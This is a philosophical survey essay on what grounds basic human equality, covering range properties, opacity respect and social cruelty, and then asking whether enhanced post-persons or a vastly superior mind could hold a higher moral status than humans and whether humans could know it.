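Gabriel Wollner's criticism concerns the second condition. Helping people who are disadvantaged by their own abilities often requires examining those abilities. If opacity respect forbids this help, Wollner writes, "so much the worse for opacity respect". An official might have to assess how badly a man manages money before she can offer him suitable support, and most people would think the support matters more than avoiding the assessment. Independence is in doubt as long as we cannot tell whether we favour opacity because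 we already believe in equality.

Floris does not say which attitude would meet all three conditions, and one is hard to find. Most attitudes that respond to a capacity grow stronger as the capacity increases. If admiration is fitting for a good pianist, more is fitting for a better one. By contrast, a mother need not love her cleverer child more, but she does not owe that love to strangers.

Buchanan's idea of mutual accountability may come closest. The woman who had her neighbour's car towed would not owe him a fuller answer if he reasoned better. The idea does not seem to presuppose that the two are equals, so it would give Floris roughly what he needs. But it may not explain why killing people is so wrong.

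Floris also sets aside the problem of where the minimum lies, because he thinks it concerns who the equals are, not whether they are equal. That seems fair as a reply to the variations objection. Explaining why Ann and Ben are equals achieves something, even if the explanation leaves open whether a particular toddler is their equal too.

### Equality without a shared property

Other philosophers think it was a mistake to look for a property that makes people equal. Sangiovanni (2017), in *Humanity without Dignity*, begins with inequality and asks when and why it is wrong to treat others as inferior. According to Galeotti (2018), in *How We Are Morally Equal*, Sangiovanni examines five ways of doing so: stigmatising people, dehumanising them, treating them as infants, treating them as objects, and using them as mere instruments. He finds social cruelty in all five. A socially cruel person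 exploits someone's vulnerability in order to attack her ability to develop and keep an integral sense of self, roughly a view of who she is that she can live by and present to others.

On Sangiovanni's account, a shopkeeper who makes black customers wait until he has served every white one wastes their time and also demeans them, and they have to keep their sense of who they are despite this. We can see that this is wrong without first finding out what makes the customers his equals. For Sangiovanni, calling them his equals largely means that he must not treat them in such ways. Sangiovanni borrows the idea of opacity from Carter but gives it a different purpose. He thinks we should keep our distance from other people because exposure makes them vulnerable to cruelty.

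One advantage of this approach is that people agree more readily about cruelty than about dignity. But Galeotti argues that the variations objection applies here too. An integral sense of self requires the ability to form and revise a picture of oneself, and people differ in this ability. Some are more divided or alienated than others, and very young children have hardly any sense of self yet. She recommends that Sangiovanni accept a range property, an idea he had dismissed because nobody had explained why having such a property equally should matter more than having the underlying capacity unequally.

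Galeotti finds the explanation in Floris's own method. When we see one person humiliate another, we presume that the victim has a sense of self, and our indignation does not depend on how deep or well thought out it is. Floris was looking for this kind of attitude, one that does not grow with the capacity it responds to. But Galeotti notes that our reactions are stronger the more vulnerable the victim is, so they might support greater protection for the weak more naturally than equality. She also concludes that people who lack autonomy have moral status and fundamental rights but not equal status, which many defenders of equality would reject.

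Floris raised a different worry in *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty* (2020), namely that an account based on cruelty may miss some wrongs. Suppose a government secretly counts the votes of university graduates twice. Nobody knows, so nobody feels demeaned and nobody's sense of self is damaged. The government has still treated the other citizens as inferiors. Sangiovanni could say that the policy expresses contempt whether or not anyone notices, since he judges discrimination by its social meaning. But calling a secret and well-meant policy cruel goes well beyond the word's ordinary meaning.

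Phillips (2021), in *Unconditional Equals*, goes further and distrusts any attempt to justify equality. She thinks that the promise of human equality has always come with conditions, and that these conditions were bound to limit it. If people are equals because they are rational, others can demand proof of their rationality, and those who did so in the past regularly concluded that women and colonised peoples failed the test. She also rejects the view that the world is merely slow to carry out a principle that everyone now accepts.

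Phillips cites a United Nations study of 75 countries in which 91 per cent of men and 86 per cent of women showed at least one bias against gender equality. This evidence is mixed, because some of those people believed that men make better political leaders, a view about ability that one can hold without thinking that women count for less. Others agreed that it is not essential for women to have the same rights as men, which is much closer to denying basic equality. She also recalls Michael Young's 1958 satire, whose society has much in common with Knowersville. In it, intelligence tests decide everyone's position, and those at the bottom lose the old consolation that they are as good as their superiors.

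For Phillips, people make equality happen by refusing to be inferiors. Attinger (2023) quotes the last words of her book, "Equality is a commitment and a claim." We commit ourselves to treating others as equals, and we make a claim on them when they deny that we are their equals. On this view, a woman who demanded the vote in 1910 had to insist on being treated as an equal, and others had to support her, but she did not first have to prove that her reason was as good as a man's.

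The history Phillips describes is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who offers to test people for equality, but it does not show that equality has no basis, since people can misuse a true principle. Rawls set his minimum very low to include people, and he thought it unwise to withhold justice even from someone who might fall below it. He also raised a difficulty for treating equality as a rule to follow rather than a fact about people. The rule must apply to the members of some class, and "we still need a natural basis for equality" to identify that class. Phillips would presumably say that the class is all human beings. But if someone asks why we should make this commitment to all humans and not only to our compatriots, it seems we must either point to something about them or decline to answer.

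Declining to answer is perhaps more respectable than it sounds. In Lipshitz's story, the citizens who cannot refute Professor Rush emigrate when the city adopts his proposal. Phillips could say that they understood equality perfectly well and acted on it by refusing to live under his system. But they would still have had no argument to offer the low scorers who stayed behind and had come to believe they deserved less.

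## Whether a large enough difference in capacity becomes a difference in status

The high scorers of Knowersville are still ordinary human beings. DeGrazia imagined people far more capable than them, in a case set in 2145, when carefully planned genetic changes have produced a distinct and fairly large population of post-persons. They typically learn ten to twelve languages, because they never lose a small child's ease in picking up speech. A memory that is average among them would be prodigious in anyone else. They can tell with almost no effort how their genes, upbringing and surroundings incline them to think and act, and they are embarrassed by their ancestors' superstitions and prejudices.

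They are also much better moral agents. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and their judgment is as good under stress as it is at leisure. They so rarely fail to do what they think is right that they regard such a failure as a sign of a psychological disorder. DeGrazia calls them reliable moral agents and us haphazard ones.

### The debate among the post-persons

The post-persons do not despise unenhanced people, since they consider such contempt just another group prejudice. But they disagree about whether they have a higher moral status. Some think that they alone are nearly inviolable, and that persons only ever imagined themselves to be so. Some of these propose a hierarchy with three levels. Others could sacrifice a post-person only in a few extreme emergencies, for example if his body blocked the only way out of a cave filling with water. The post-persons are so impartial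 that they would agree to this even while it was happening to them. An ordinary person's interests would count as much as a post-person's in adding up benefits and harms, but others could sacrifice her whenever that did the most good overall. Animals' interests would count for somewhat less. Other post-persons who believe in a hierarchy recognise only two levels, reliable moral agents and all other sentient beings, which gives humans the same status as dogs.

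Their opponents also disagree with each other. Some hold that personhood is enough for full moral status, so post-persons are lucky to have their abilities but may not use ordinary persons as tools. Others, citing Bentham and Singer, hold that all sentient beings have the same status.

DeGrazia is unsure who is right. He claims only that the post-persons have about as much reason to rank themselves above persons as persons have to rank themselves above animals. This is no problem for someone who denies that humans outrank animals, but anyone who thinks they do must either accept a status above ours or explain why the two cases differ.

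Buchanan's explanation is that persons and post-persons can both be accountable for what they do, while animals cannot. DeGrazia replied that even a trained dog is slightly accountable. Buchanan denied that dogs are, but DeGrazia also gave the example of a child who is too young to be a moral agent but old enough to be expected not to hit other children. She clearly has some capacity for accountability. Yet hardly anyone thinks she has a lower moral status than her parents because she is less accountable, so her case seems to show that a large shortfall in this capacity need not lower a being's moral status.

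The case of 2145 may also be too modest for its purpose. Some people already speak a dozen languages, some have exceptional memories, and some are unusually fair and strong-willed. We would not give a higher moral status to a woman who had all these qualities, however much we admired her. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's merits and comes in degrees, from recognition respect, which we owe to all persons equally. As Floris points out, Darwall denies that recognition respect comes in degrees because degrees would conflict with treating persons as equals. That reason assumes equality, so the distinction cannot show that post-persons would deserve only more esteem and still be our equals.

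Arneson raises a similar challenge within the human species. Suppose someone claims that the difference between the most perceptive saints and the most unreflective villains is as important as the difference between beings who are barely persons and beings who just miss being persons. Arneson asks what is wrong with this claim and finds no satisfactory answer. Anyone who replies that the saints and villains are too close together for the difference to affect their status concedes that a larger difference could affect it.

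### McMahan's three groups

McMahan's comparison covers a much wider range of capacities. It begins with people he calls radically cognitively limited, whose psychological capacities and potential have never been higher than those of the most developed animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that we can make sense of such a comparison. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan replies by describing how a brain develops. A newly conscious fetus has lower capacities than an adult chimpanzee, and a child of a few years has higher ones, so at some point in between, the developing human's capacities must be broadly comparable to the chimpanzee's. If the brain stopped developing then, the person's capacities would stay at about that level. Kittay also observes that some people with severe cognitive limitations unmistakably appreciate music. McMahan allows that if no animal can do this, these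 people may not belong in the group he describes.

Most people believe that humans with radical cognitive limitations have the same moral status as other humans. If other humans would also have the same status as supra-persons, all three groups would be equals. By McMahan's definition, supra-persons exceed us by more than we exceed the highest animals. If our lead over those animals is *g*, humans with radical cognitive limitations are at least *g* below us and supra-persons are more than *g* above us, so the two groups are more than 2*g* apart. Yet many people think that a gap of *g* explains why a chimpanzee has a much lower status than we do.

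The argument can support equality. Anyone confident that humans with radical cognitive limitations are our equals already accepts that a capacity gap of *g* need not affect status, which is a precedent for accepting supra-persons as equals. Confidence that supra-persons are our equals is likewise a precedent for including humans with radical cognitive limitations.

But someone could equally start from the conviction that a gap of more than 2*g* must matter, and conclude that at least one of the two equalities is false. McMahan thinks that if sacrificing a supra-person would be harder to justify than sacrificing one of us, this strongly suggests that differences in status depend on differences in psychological capacity. That would cast doubt on the status of humans with radical cognitive limitations. Many readers will be surer that these people are our equals than of anything about supra-persons,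 so they will reject the premise that sacrificing a supra-person would be harder to justify.

McMahan's evidence that status depends on capacity comes partly from his students. He has often asked them why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel. They mention self-consciousness, planning, language and the ability to tell right from wrong, and he cannot recall anyone mentioning membership of the human species. This is weak evidence about humans with radical cognitive limitations, since the students might have answered differently if he had asked why it would be wrong to kill such a human. McMahan also thinks that belief in the equality of these humans may be shallower than it seems. Hardly anyone argues for devoting a disproportionate share of resources to their well-being, as principles that favour the worst off might require. But nobody proposes killing one of them for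 organs that could save several others, so people seem firmly committed to their equality when it comes to killing.

Basing moral status on species would not easily protect us from being outranked by supra-persons. They might differ from us enough to be another species, and McMahan finds it odd that we would then need a biologist to tell us their moral status.

There may be a better way to avoid the dilemma. McMahan notes that if humans with radical cognitive limitations share our status, high psychological capacities must be sufficient for that status but not necessary. Perhaps these humans are our equals because of their place in human families and communities, while supra-persons would be our equals because they and we can hold each other accountable. All three groups would still be equal, just as citizens by birth and naturalised citizens are. But the equality of humans with radical cognitive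 limitations would no longer be a precedent for ignoring gaps in capacity, because their status would not depend on capacity, and the comparison would lose much of its force in both directions.

### Three ranges on an invented scale

Suppose a scale of capacity puts the highest animals at 5, ordinary humans between 60 and 140, and a superior mind at 10,000. A range property could explain why the humans are equals, but there are several ranges to choose from.

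| Range | Humans from 60 to 140 | Mind at 10,000 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the top: 50 or more | All inside | Inside | The mind and the humans are equals |
| Capped: from 50 to 200 | All inside | Outside | The mind belongs to another class, of unspecified rank |
| Nested: 50 or more, with an inner range of 1,000 or more | All in the outer range only | In both | The mind has any further protections that go with the inner range |

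All the humans count equally under each of these ranges, so human equality gives us no reason to prefer one range to another. The most capable human scores about 2.3 times as high as the least capable, and the mind scores about 71 times as high as the most capable human. But we can't tell from the idea of a range whether either ratio matters. Rawls set a minimum but no maximum, which suggests an open range. His example of the circle would illustrate a capped range just as well, since a point can leave a circle by moving too far in any direction.

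A capped range is the hardest to defend. If the cap were 200, a person who improved from 199 to 201 would stop counting as a person because she got better at what made her one. A cap does make sense for some protections. For example, a customer's right to cancel a contract within two weeks would be pointless for a mind that never misjudged a contract. But this is a difference in what is useful to someone, not in status, just as dogs benefit from being walked and dolphins don't.

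Nested ranges would suit the post-persons who believe in a hierarchy. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests how such ranges might arise. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider ethical norms. Humans can do both, and another being might have both capacities and a third we cannot conceive of. Schwitzgebel thinks people who base moral standing on a single capacity can resist this possibility, but those who base it on several have no clear reason to think humans have them all. The mind at 10,000, though, only has more of what we have, rather than something new. Schwitzgebel notes that we do not give more consideration to people who feel more joy and suffering than others, or who reason better. To outrank us on the same scale, he says, a being might need so much more of a capacity that the difference became one of kind. DeGrazia believes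 this can happen, but it is hard to say why it would happen at 1,000 and not at 500 or 5,000.

Arguments from the size of a gap also need a scale on which distances are meaningful. Another scale could put the mind at 180 while leaving the average human at 100 and the animals at 5. The ranking would be the same, but the mind would now be only 80 points above the average human, less than the 95 points between that human and the animals. Such changes don't affect range properties, because we can move their boundaries along with the scores. Some abilities have natural units, such as the number of words someone can remember, but it is much less clear what would make one being's practical reason exceed another's by twice as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

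*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the possibility that status rises with capacity along a curve that gets steadily flatter, which someone might use to do without ranges. If a being with capacity *c* had a status of 100*c*/(*c* + 20), the animals would have a status of 20, the humans would range from 75 to 87.5, and the mind would have 99.8. The mind would be only about 12 points above the most capable human, but the most capable human would be about as far above the least capable one. This curve therefore brings the mind close to us without making humans equal to one another.

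Another of the paper's arguments limits how far a superior mind could outrank us if the ranges are nested. The paper argues that nobody can justify the exact position of a threshold, so crossing one should change status only moderately, and any large difference in status must depend on distance from the threshold. Suppose a dolphin is just below the threshold of personhood and a three-year-old child is just above it. The dolphin's status can then be only moderately lower than the child's and, if the child and an adult are equals, only moderately lower than the adult's. The paper concludes that persons cannot be both equal to one another and greatly superior to all animals.

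The same reasoning applies to the inner range that starts at 1,000. A being at 999 would be our equal, and a being at 1,001 would be the equal of the mind at 10,000. If the difference between 999 and 1,001 can have only a moderate effect, the mind can have only a moderately higher status than we do, however far it exceeds us. This would rule out the hierarchy in which post-persons are nearly inviolable and others may sacrifice us whenever it does the most good. The argument applies even if there are never any beings between 140 and 10,000 for the threshold to treat arbitrarily. The post-persons of 2145 came from human ancestors through a series of genetic changes, so beings close to the line could easily have existed.

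### An observer who sees through us

The choice between these ranges has to depend on why we should ignore differences inside them. If the reason is that people owe one another opacity respect, it favours an open range. Applying an inner range would mean grading the capacities behind an agent's choices and letting the grade affect what others owe her, which Carter forbids. If the superior mind solved a problem that no one else could, we could honour the achievement without giving the mind a higher rank.

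It is less clear that the mind would owe us the same restraint. It might see through an adult's reasons as easily as a father sees that his four-year-old, who says she needs another glass of water, is afraid of the dark. But on Carter's account, respect consists in not acting on certain assessments, and he accepts that the differences beneath a range property are real. So the mind could know exactly how well each of us reasons and still be bound to disregard it. Similarly, a psychiatrist working as a polling clerk may notice a voter's poor judgement without trying to, but must still give her a ballot.

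Carter's requirement applies only above a minimum, however, so adults do not owe opacity to small children. If the minimum is a fixed level of agency, human adults reach it whoever is observing them. But if it depends on how simple someone seems to the observer, we might be as far below the mind's minimum as the four-year-old is below her father's. A fixed minimum fits the case of children better. A four-year-old needs someone to find out what she understands because of what she cannot yet do for herself, and she would need this even if no one cleverer were around. Likewise, an ordinary adult does not start to need it when a genius is present.

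The mind could still ask why the minimum should be so low. We probably set it at the point where people can manage their lives tolerably well, and what we count as "tolerably" reflects what we are used to. Even if the mind were right to set it higher, that would not prove that we had a lower moral status. Floris thinks opacity is the wrong attitude towards children, but he concludes that their equality needs another basis. If we fell below the higher minimum, our equality might need another basis too.

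An argument from ignorance would be weaker. If we should treat people as equals only because we measure their capacities badly, this argument would give a superior mind that measured accurately and had no prejudices no reason to treat us as its equals.

### Whether luck can explain so large a difference

According to the contingency argument, a person's extra capacity cannot raise her status because it is a matter of luck. The post-persons of 2145 did nothing to earn their genes, and a mind at 10,000 would have done no more to earn its design or ancestry than a gifted child has done to earn her talents. If the argument works for small differences, it should also work for enormous ones, and the range should have no upper limit.

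Christiano (2014) says that if differences in reason are like differences in talent, they call for some kind of redistribution. Among humans, this might mean extra teaching for slow learners. If a superior mind shared our world, every human would be a slow learner by comparison, and the mind might owe compensation to all of us. Christiano's alternative is to accept a modest inequality of status, but that inequality would be hard to keep modest if one being had 71 times the capacity of the most capable human.

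Christiano answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that giving a chimpanzee human reason would produce a new kind of being. This makes the contingency argument harder to extend to superior minds, because raising a human's mental capacity from 100 to 10,000 seems likely to produce a new kind of being too. His example of the two listeners suggests a test. We might think it unfair to withhold a drug that would let someone hear as much in Beethoven as her neighbour does, but would it be unfair to withhold one that raised her mental capacity to 10,000?

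McMahan, writing on enhancement, thinks that a human with radical cognitive limitations would survive being given ordinary capacities, but would have only a weak interest in the change beforehand, because there would be so little psychological continuity with the later person. He says the same of animals. A woman who would wake up tomorrow with a vastly superior mind might also have little reason to want this for her own sake. If so, the difference between her and the superior mind would not be the kind of difference in talent that fairness requires us to correct.

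Suppose instead that her capacities grew by 10 per cent a year. She would pass 10,000 in the forty-ninth year, and each year she would remember the last one and continue with most of her projects. No single year's improvement would seem to turn her into a new kind of being, so perhaps the superior mind would only be a very talented woman. But a chimpanzee that started at 5 and improved at the same rate would pass 100 in the thirty-second year. If gradual improvement shows that the superior mind differs from us only in talent, it seems to show the same about us and chimpanzees. This is DeGrazia's parity claim again. Christiano would need to explain why the chimpanzee becomes a new kind of being and the woman does not.

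### Beings who never committed themselves to equality

Phillips describes equality as both a commitment and a claim. The post-persons of 2145 might inherit the commitment from their human ancestors, but a mind from elsewhere would break no promise by treating us as inferiors. Slaveholders had made no commitment to the people they enslaved either, and this did not excuse them. Enslaved people could claim equality whatever slaveholders had agreed to, and we could make the same claim on a superior mind, which would understand it. If that mind asked why it should accept the claim, though, we would have to say something about ourselves that gave it a reason.

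Carter's view that societies construct moral status raises a similar question. A superior mind that joined our society would be subject to our rules, as immigrants are subject to laws they had no part in making, but one that stayed outside could construct its own system of ranks. Carter also says how societies ought to construct status, though, and if his reason is that agency deserves respect, that reason applies to outsiders too.

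Some other explanations of human equality would give outsiders no reason to respect it, or even a reason not to. Arneson discusses Nozick's later suggestion that members of each species may favour their own kind, and objects that this would be at most a permission, not a duty. To show how strange such a duty would be, he imagines a Martian who would prefer to save ten ordinary humans over one Martian with dementia, but saves the Martian because of its supposed duty to its species. If humans owed one another equality only out of loyalty to their species, superior beings could cite the same kind of loyalty as a reason to favour their own kind over us.

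A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay rejects ranking by capacity altogether. The reader argues that, in the tradition that God made human beings in his image, they all receive equal dignity from being created, and nobody can grade it. If that is true, superior minds would also have to respect human dignity. But it leaves open whether God gave superior minds the same dignity or a greater one.

Bargaining offers the least security. In the philosopher David Gauthier's theory, moral rules are constraints that each party accepts because it expects to benefit from them. Arneson points out that beings with little power to make credible threats or offers would get little or no consideration. A superior mind would have reason to accept us as equals only while we had something to give or withhold, and it might soon need nothing from us.

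Rawls asks whether a being can give justice, and a being can do this even when nobody needs anything from it. A shopkeeper who gives a billionaire the correct change has treated him justly, although he would never have missed the money. He owes her the same honesty in return, even if he could count the coins faster.

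## Whether humans could know that a being had higher status

A superior mind might treat the shopkeeper with perfect honesty and still tell her that it had a higher moral status than she did. If she asked why, it might say that no human could understand the reason. Agar argues that we should expect such an answer, and that it would not justify disbelieving the mind. He also holds that humans already have some evidence for a status above their own, although no being has yet claimed one. He reasons that people without such a status could not describe it, that they should rely on beings who reason better than they do, and that those beings would probably find that the status exists.

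### Why we might be unable to describe it

Buchanan had asked believers in a higher status to describe it. Their failure might mean that there is nothing to describe. Similarly, nobody can imagine how a being, however intelligent, would prove that the square root of 2 is a fraction, because no such proof is possible. Agar instead thinks we can't describe the kind of reasoning that gave post-persons their status because we would have to be able to do it to understand it. He compares Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. Many people can say that Gödel showed arithmetic to be incomplete, but someone who really understands the theorem could write out the key steps of the proof, even if it took her all day. Likewise, anyone who really understood a post-person's reasoning could do some of it, and even "error-riddled, halting performances" would make her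 a post-person. Other post-persons might think her dull, but they should accept her as an equal. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), his reply to commentators, Agar applies the same reasoning to mice. If they understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons outrank them, they would be persons.

Oddly, this means that no post-person could successfully explain to a human why it outranked her. She would have only the post-person's word for it unless she understood the explanation, in which case the explanation would no longer be true of her.

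But people can often describe an ability they lack. A man with no ear for music can say what absolute pitch is, test a child for it by playing notes on a piano, and see why it would help a violinist. Someone who could never follow Gödel's proof can still learn what Gödel proved and why the result disappointed mathematicians who had hoped to prove every truth of arithmetic. Lacking a capacity seems to limit how deeply we understand it without preventing us from describing it, and Buchanan asked only for a description.

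Agar also assumes that a higher status would rest on something cognitive. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, suggests strength of will instead. He imagines being so tired on a bus that he grabs the last seat ahead of a heavily pregnant woman. He defines post-persons as beings who would always do what they believed to be right. Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, mentions telepathy, lives lasting hundreds of centuries and pleasures beyond our imagination, any of which could give post-persons interests that we do not have. These possibilities are easy to describe, but none is clearly a case of higher status, because Rakić's post-persons may only have better characters than ours and Sparrow's may only have more at stake.

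Schwitzgebel suggests more cautiously that whatever would give a being higher moral status than ours may be as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. That would explain why nobody has met Buchanan's demand, but it is not evidence that a higher status exists. Agar grants in his reply that our cluelessness about post-persons is compatible with their being either possible or impossible.

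### Trusting better reasoners

If we cannot examine the basis of a higher status ourselves, we might rely on someone who can. Agar compares this to the way moderately talented students defer to better mathematicians. It still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because people with better mathematical judgement do. Similarly, he thinks we should accept the sincere conclusions about moral status of beings who reason far better than we do.

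Agar supports this with an account of moral truth from the philosopher Michael Smith. As he presents it, a moral claim is true if people would assent to it under conditions of ideal rationality and ideal information. Neither humans nor post-persons would meet those conditions, but Agar thinks post-persons would come closer. They would know every morally relevant fact that we know and more, so their conclusions would be more likely to survive to the end of inquiry.

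But knowing more facts does not always bring someone nearer to the truth. A detective who finds the cook's fingerprints on the murder weapon knows more than a colleague who has found nothing. Until he learns that the weapon was the cook's own kitchen knife, though, he may be more likely than his colleague to accuse the wrong person.

David Wasserman, one of the commentators on Agar's article, objected to treating moral truths like mathematical ones. He thought it extreme, even for someone who believes in objective moral truths, to expect that experts will eventually work them all out by reasoning. Smith had appealed more modestly to the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women. These examples fit Agar's argument poorly. People did not come to reject slavery by deferring to better reasoners, and some very good reasoners, including Aristotle,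 had defended it. Members of the groups whose status was in dispute, such as Wollstonecraft and Firmin, took part in the argument. If they had left the matter to their supposed superiors, the eventual agreement would be much weaker evidence.

Students also have reasons to trust mathematicians that we might not have to trust post-persons. A student who doubts that 0.99 recurring equals 1 can check by multiplying a third, which is 0.33 recurring, by three. Mathematicians agree about the result, and none of them gains if students believe it. DeGrazia's post-persons of 2145 disagree about their own status, so we would have to decide which of them to believe. Those who claimed to outrank us would gain a good deal if we believed them. Agar's requirement of sincerity rules out lying but not self-deception, and many slaveholders probably believed sincerely that they were superior to the people they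 enslaved.

Rakić takes deference much further, arguing that morally enhanced post-persons would make better moral judgements than we do, so if they decided to annihilate us, that decision would be morally superior to our wish to go on existing. He regards this as a deductive proof. But a being can have better judgement than ours and still be wrong in a particular case, just as a grandmaster sometimes blunders against a weaker player. If Rakić means that morally enhanced beings judge better every time, we could not know that a being was morally enhanced without first knowing that it was right about matters such as annihilating us.

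We also have no post-persons to consult, whereas a student who believes her teacher about 0.99 recurring has heard the teacher's answer. In his reply, Agar writes that mere persons can infer higher statuses indirectly, from the predicted judgements of beings without our cognitive limits. But our prediction can be no more reliable than our grounds for making it. For now, deferring to such beings adds no evidence, and the inference depends on whether Agar has good reason to predict that they would find a status above ours.

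### From three statuses to a fourth

Agar bases his prediction on what he calls a moderately strong inductive argument. He holds that the capacities behind moral status have no upper limit. Someone could in principle know English perfectly, because the language contains only what its speakers collectively know. Mathematics almost certainly extends beyond anything humans could know, and he thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics. Many philosophers already recognise three statuses: rocks have a status of zero, sentient non-persons such as sheep and toads count for something, and persons count for more. Since these three fall within the small range of mental powers that we know, he thinks there is probably at least one more in the limitless range beyond it. He considers his argument stronger than that of scientists who search for intelligent life on other planets, because they have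 only one example and he has three.

As Agar accepts, a capacity can grow without limit while the status it confers stops rising. A similar induction fails in geometry. Euclid's *Elements* contains a proof that there are only five regular solids, which are shapes like the cube whose faces are identical regular polygons that meet in the same way at every corner. The ancient Greeks knew all five, which have between four and twenty faces. Because there is no limit to the number of faces a solid can have, someone who knew these five might wrongly expect to find more regular solids with over twenty faces.

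Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, object to how Agar counts his evidence, beginning with his example of rocks. Agar says rocks have a status because we understand the advice to sacrifice a rock rather than a person, whereas we would have no idea how to sacrifice the concept of roundness. They reply that a rock has no interests, so nobody can save or sacrifice it except metaphorically. People talk of saving jewellery from a fire, but only because the jewellery matters to someone. Agar's own definitions support this reply, since only beings with moral standing have a status to compare, and a rock has no standing.

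If the rocks are left out, Agar has two statuses and only one case in which greater mental powers raise a being from one to the other, so he has no more examples than the scientists have. Even that case is disputable, since DeGrazia's Interests Model gives sheep and persons the same moral status.

Mihailov and Dragomir also object that Agar infers a new type of thing from other types. We infer another sunrise from past sunrises, and we might infer intelligent life elsewhere from intelligent life on Earth, but nobody has observed a post-person. They allow that an induction could move from known types to an unknown one if the types formed a uniform series. If we knew that *Homo erectus* had one moral status because of its cognitive powers, and that *Homo sapiens* had a higher one because of greater powers of the same sort, we could be more confident of a still higher status. But on the view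 Agar describes, sheep have their status because they can feel and persons have theirs because they can reason, so the two statuses depend on different kinds of capacity and do not form such a series.

This objection may be too strict about types. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted several undiscovered elements from gaps in the pattern of his table of known elements. Other chemists found three of them within fifteen years.

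Agar lacks this kind of background knowledge, and here Mihailov and Dragomir are on firmer ground. The search for extraterrestrial life starts from one example, but scientists also know a lot about physics, biology and how common planets like Earth are. Theory can even outweigh many examples. People had knocked countless piggy banks and pencil boxes together without anything interesting happening, but physicists rightly expected a different result from slamming subatomic particles together. Someone without a theory needs many cases, such as all the boiled lobsters that lead us to expect the next one to turn red. Agar has very few cases and no theory of how greater mental powers would produce a higher status, and to supply one he would have to give the description he thinks we cannot give.

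Michael Hauskeller, another commentator, also found no sufficient grounds for expecting enhanced beings to outrank us. He thinks people use "moral status" mostly as a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that they consider morally relevant. A rock has zero status because it cannot feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt or kill it. If he is right, we learn little from counting statuses unless we know which differences they stand for. We can name harms that a sheep can suffer and a rock cannot, and wrongs that we could do to a person but not to a sheep, such as breaking a promise. To expect a further status, we would need some idea of a wrong that we could do to a post-person but not to one another.

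The induction also works only if there are facts about moral status for superior beings to discover. Mihailov and Dragomir note that if statuses are conventions, we decide whether to grant enhanced beings a higher one.

### If superior minds judged us their equals

Wasserman also doubted that superior beings who reasoned in good faith would be likely to rank themselves above us. The history that Mihailov and Dragomir cite gives this doubt some support. Over time, people have extended rights to women, children, disabled people and members of oppressed races, and have begun in some cases to treat chimpanzees as persons, but they have not added new levels at the top. Mihailov and Dragomir also mention Peter Singer's idea that reason works like an escalator, carrying those who use it towards equal consideration for all sentient beings. If Singer is right, better reasoners should be less inclined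 to rank themselves above others. The historical evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because humans have never met a being that might outrank them and so have had no reason to add a level above their own.

If superior minds considered the question and concluded that all persons, themselves included, have the same status, Agar's reasoning would require us to accept that conclusion just as much as the opposite one. Someone who trusted the minds only when they gave one of the two answers would not be deferring to them.

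We would even have somewhat better reason to believe the minds if they judged us their equals. Agar's argument about description applies only to capacities that we lack. If the minds thought our ability to answer for our actions made us their equals, they could explain why, and we could check their reasoning much as people check a proof they would never have found themselves. We would still have to take their word that none of their further capacities made a difference, but they would be saying so against their own interest.

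Deference could also undermine beliefs that Agar relies on. Superior minds might tell us that sheep are our equals, or that the whole idea of moral status is a mistake. His induction starts from our present belief that persons outrank sheep and sheep outrank rocks. If we judge moral status so poorly that we should defer to others, it is unclear why we should trust our own count of the statuses. Agar could answer that we judge badly only above our own level, which would fit his claim that lower beings cannot understand higher ones. But for centuries people were confidently wrong about the moral status of others at their own level.

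### Evidence for a claim to outrank us

Great intelligence would not show that a being had higher moral status than we do, because a being could be far more intelligent than us and still be our equal. The being's inability to explain its status to us would not be evidence either. On Agar's view, a being that really had higher status could not explain it to us, but someone making a false claim would be equally unable to, so we would need other evidence.

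People put the interests of human infants before those of animals with a better claim to be persons, and Sparrow takes this to show that, in practice, they care about being human. He suspects that groups mark themselves off as higher partly by mistreating those below them, or by being free to. We should therefore be suspicious if a being claimed higher status by a criterion that all of its own kind met and nobody else did, and more suspicious if it changed the criterion whenever a human met it.

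Superior beings could also make an honest mistake about us. Sparrow imagines that post-persons develop a new form of social cooperation, hold one another accountable within it, and come to treat taking part as the test of practical reason, which we would fail. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might see us as gadflies that cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason. Creatures that communicated directly from brain to brain might struggle to recognise coherent moral claims in our speech. But a being that ranked us below it on these grounds would be making a claim about our abilities, which we know something about. We could at least try to show it that we keep promises, give reasons and change our minds when given better ones.

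Judgements against the judge's own interests would be more convincing, like the one some of DeGrazia's post-persons make in the flooding cave. We could ask a being that ranked itself above us whether the same reasoning would lead it to accept a lower rank than a still more capable being. A third kind of mind with nothing to gain either way would be a better judge than the claimant or any of us.

Perhaps a woman who had the higher capacities for a year and then lost them would too. If Agar is right, she could no longer understand what had set her above other people, and she would again be one of those who stood to lose by it. But she might remember that it had convinced her. Even then, she might be wrong, like someone who wakes up sure of having solved a great problem in a dream but can't remember the solution.

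We could also test a being's moral judgement on questions we can think through ourselves. It might advise people for many years on matters in which it had no stake, such as how to divide an inheritance or when to forgive a friend. If people who had thought its advice wrong kept finding on reflection that it was right, they would have some reason to trust it further. But the being would have a great deal at stake in its claim to outrank us, and we could never check that claim afterwards. People who trusted its advice about their families might still reasonably refuse to let it sacrifice one of them solely because it said it outranked us.

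## Whether humans would lose protection if higher beings existed

Suppose a being has higher moral status than humans. The woman who lives next door to it still has every ability she had before it arrived, including the ability to plan her life, keep promises and answer for what she does. If the being never wrongs anyone, it is not obvious why she should be any less safe than before.

To reassure people who feared enhancement, Buchanan argued that persons have their rights because of the characteristics that make them persons, and that they would not lose those characteristics when somebody else gained new ones. He seems to be right about status, since a person can keep the same status when someone else gains a higher one.

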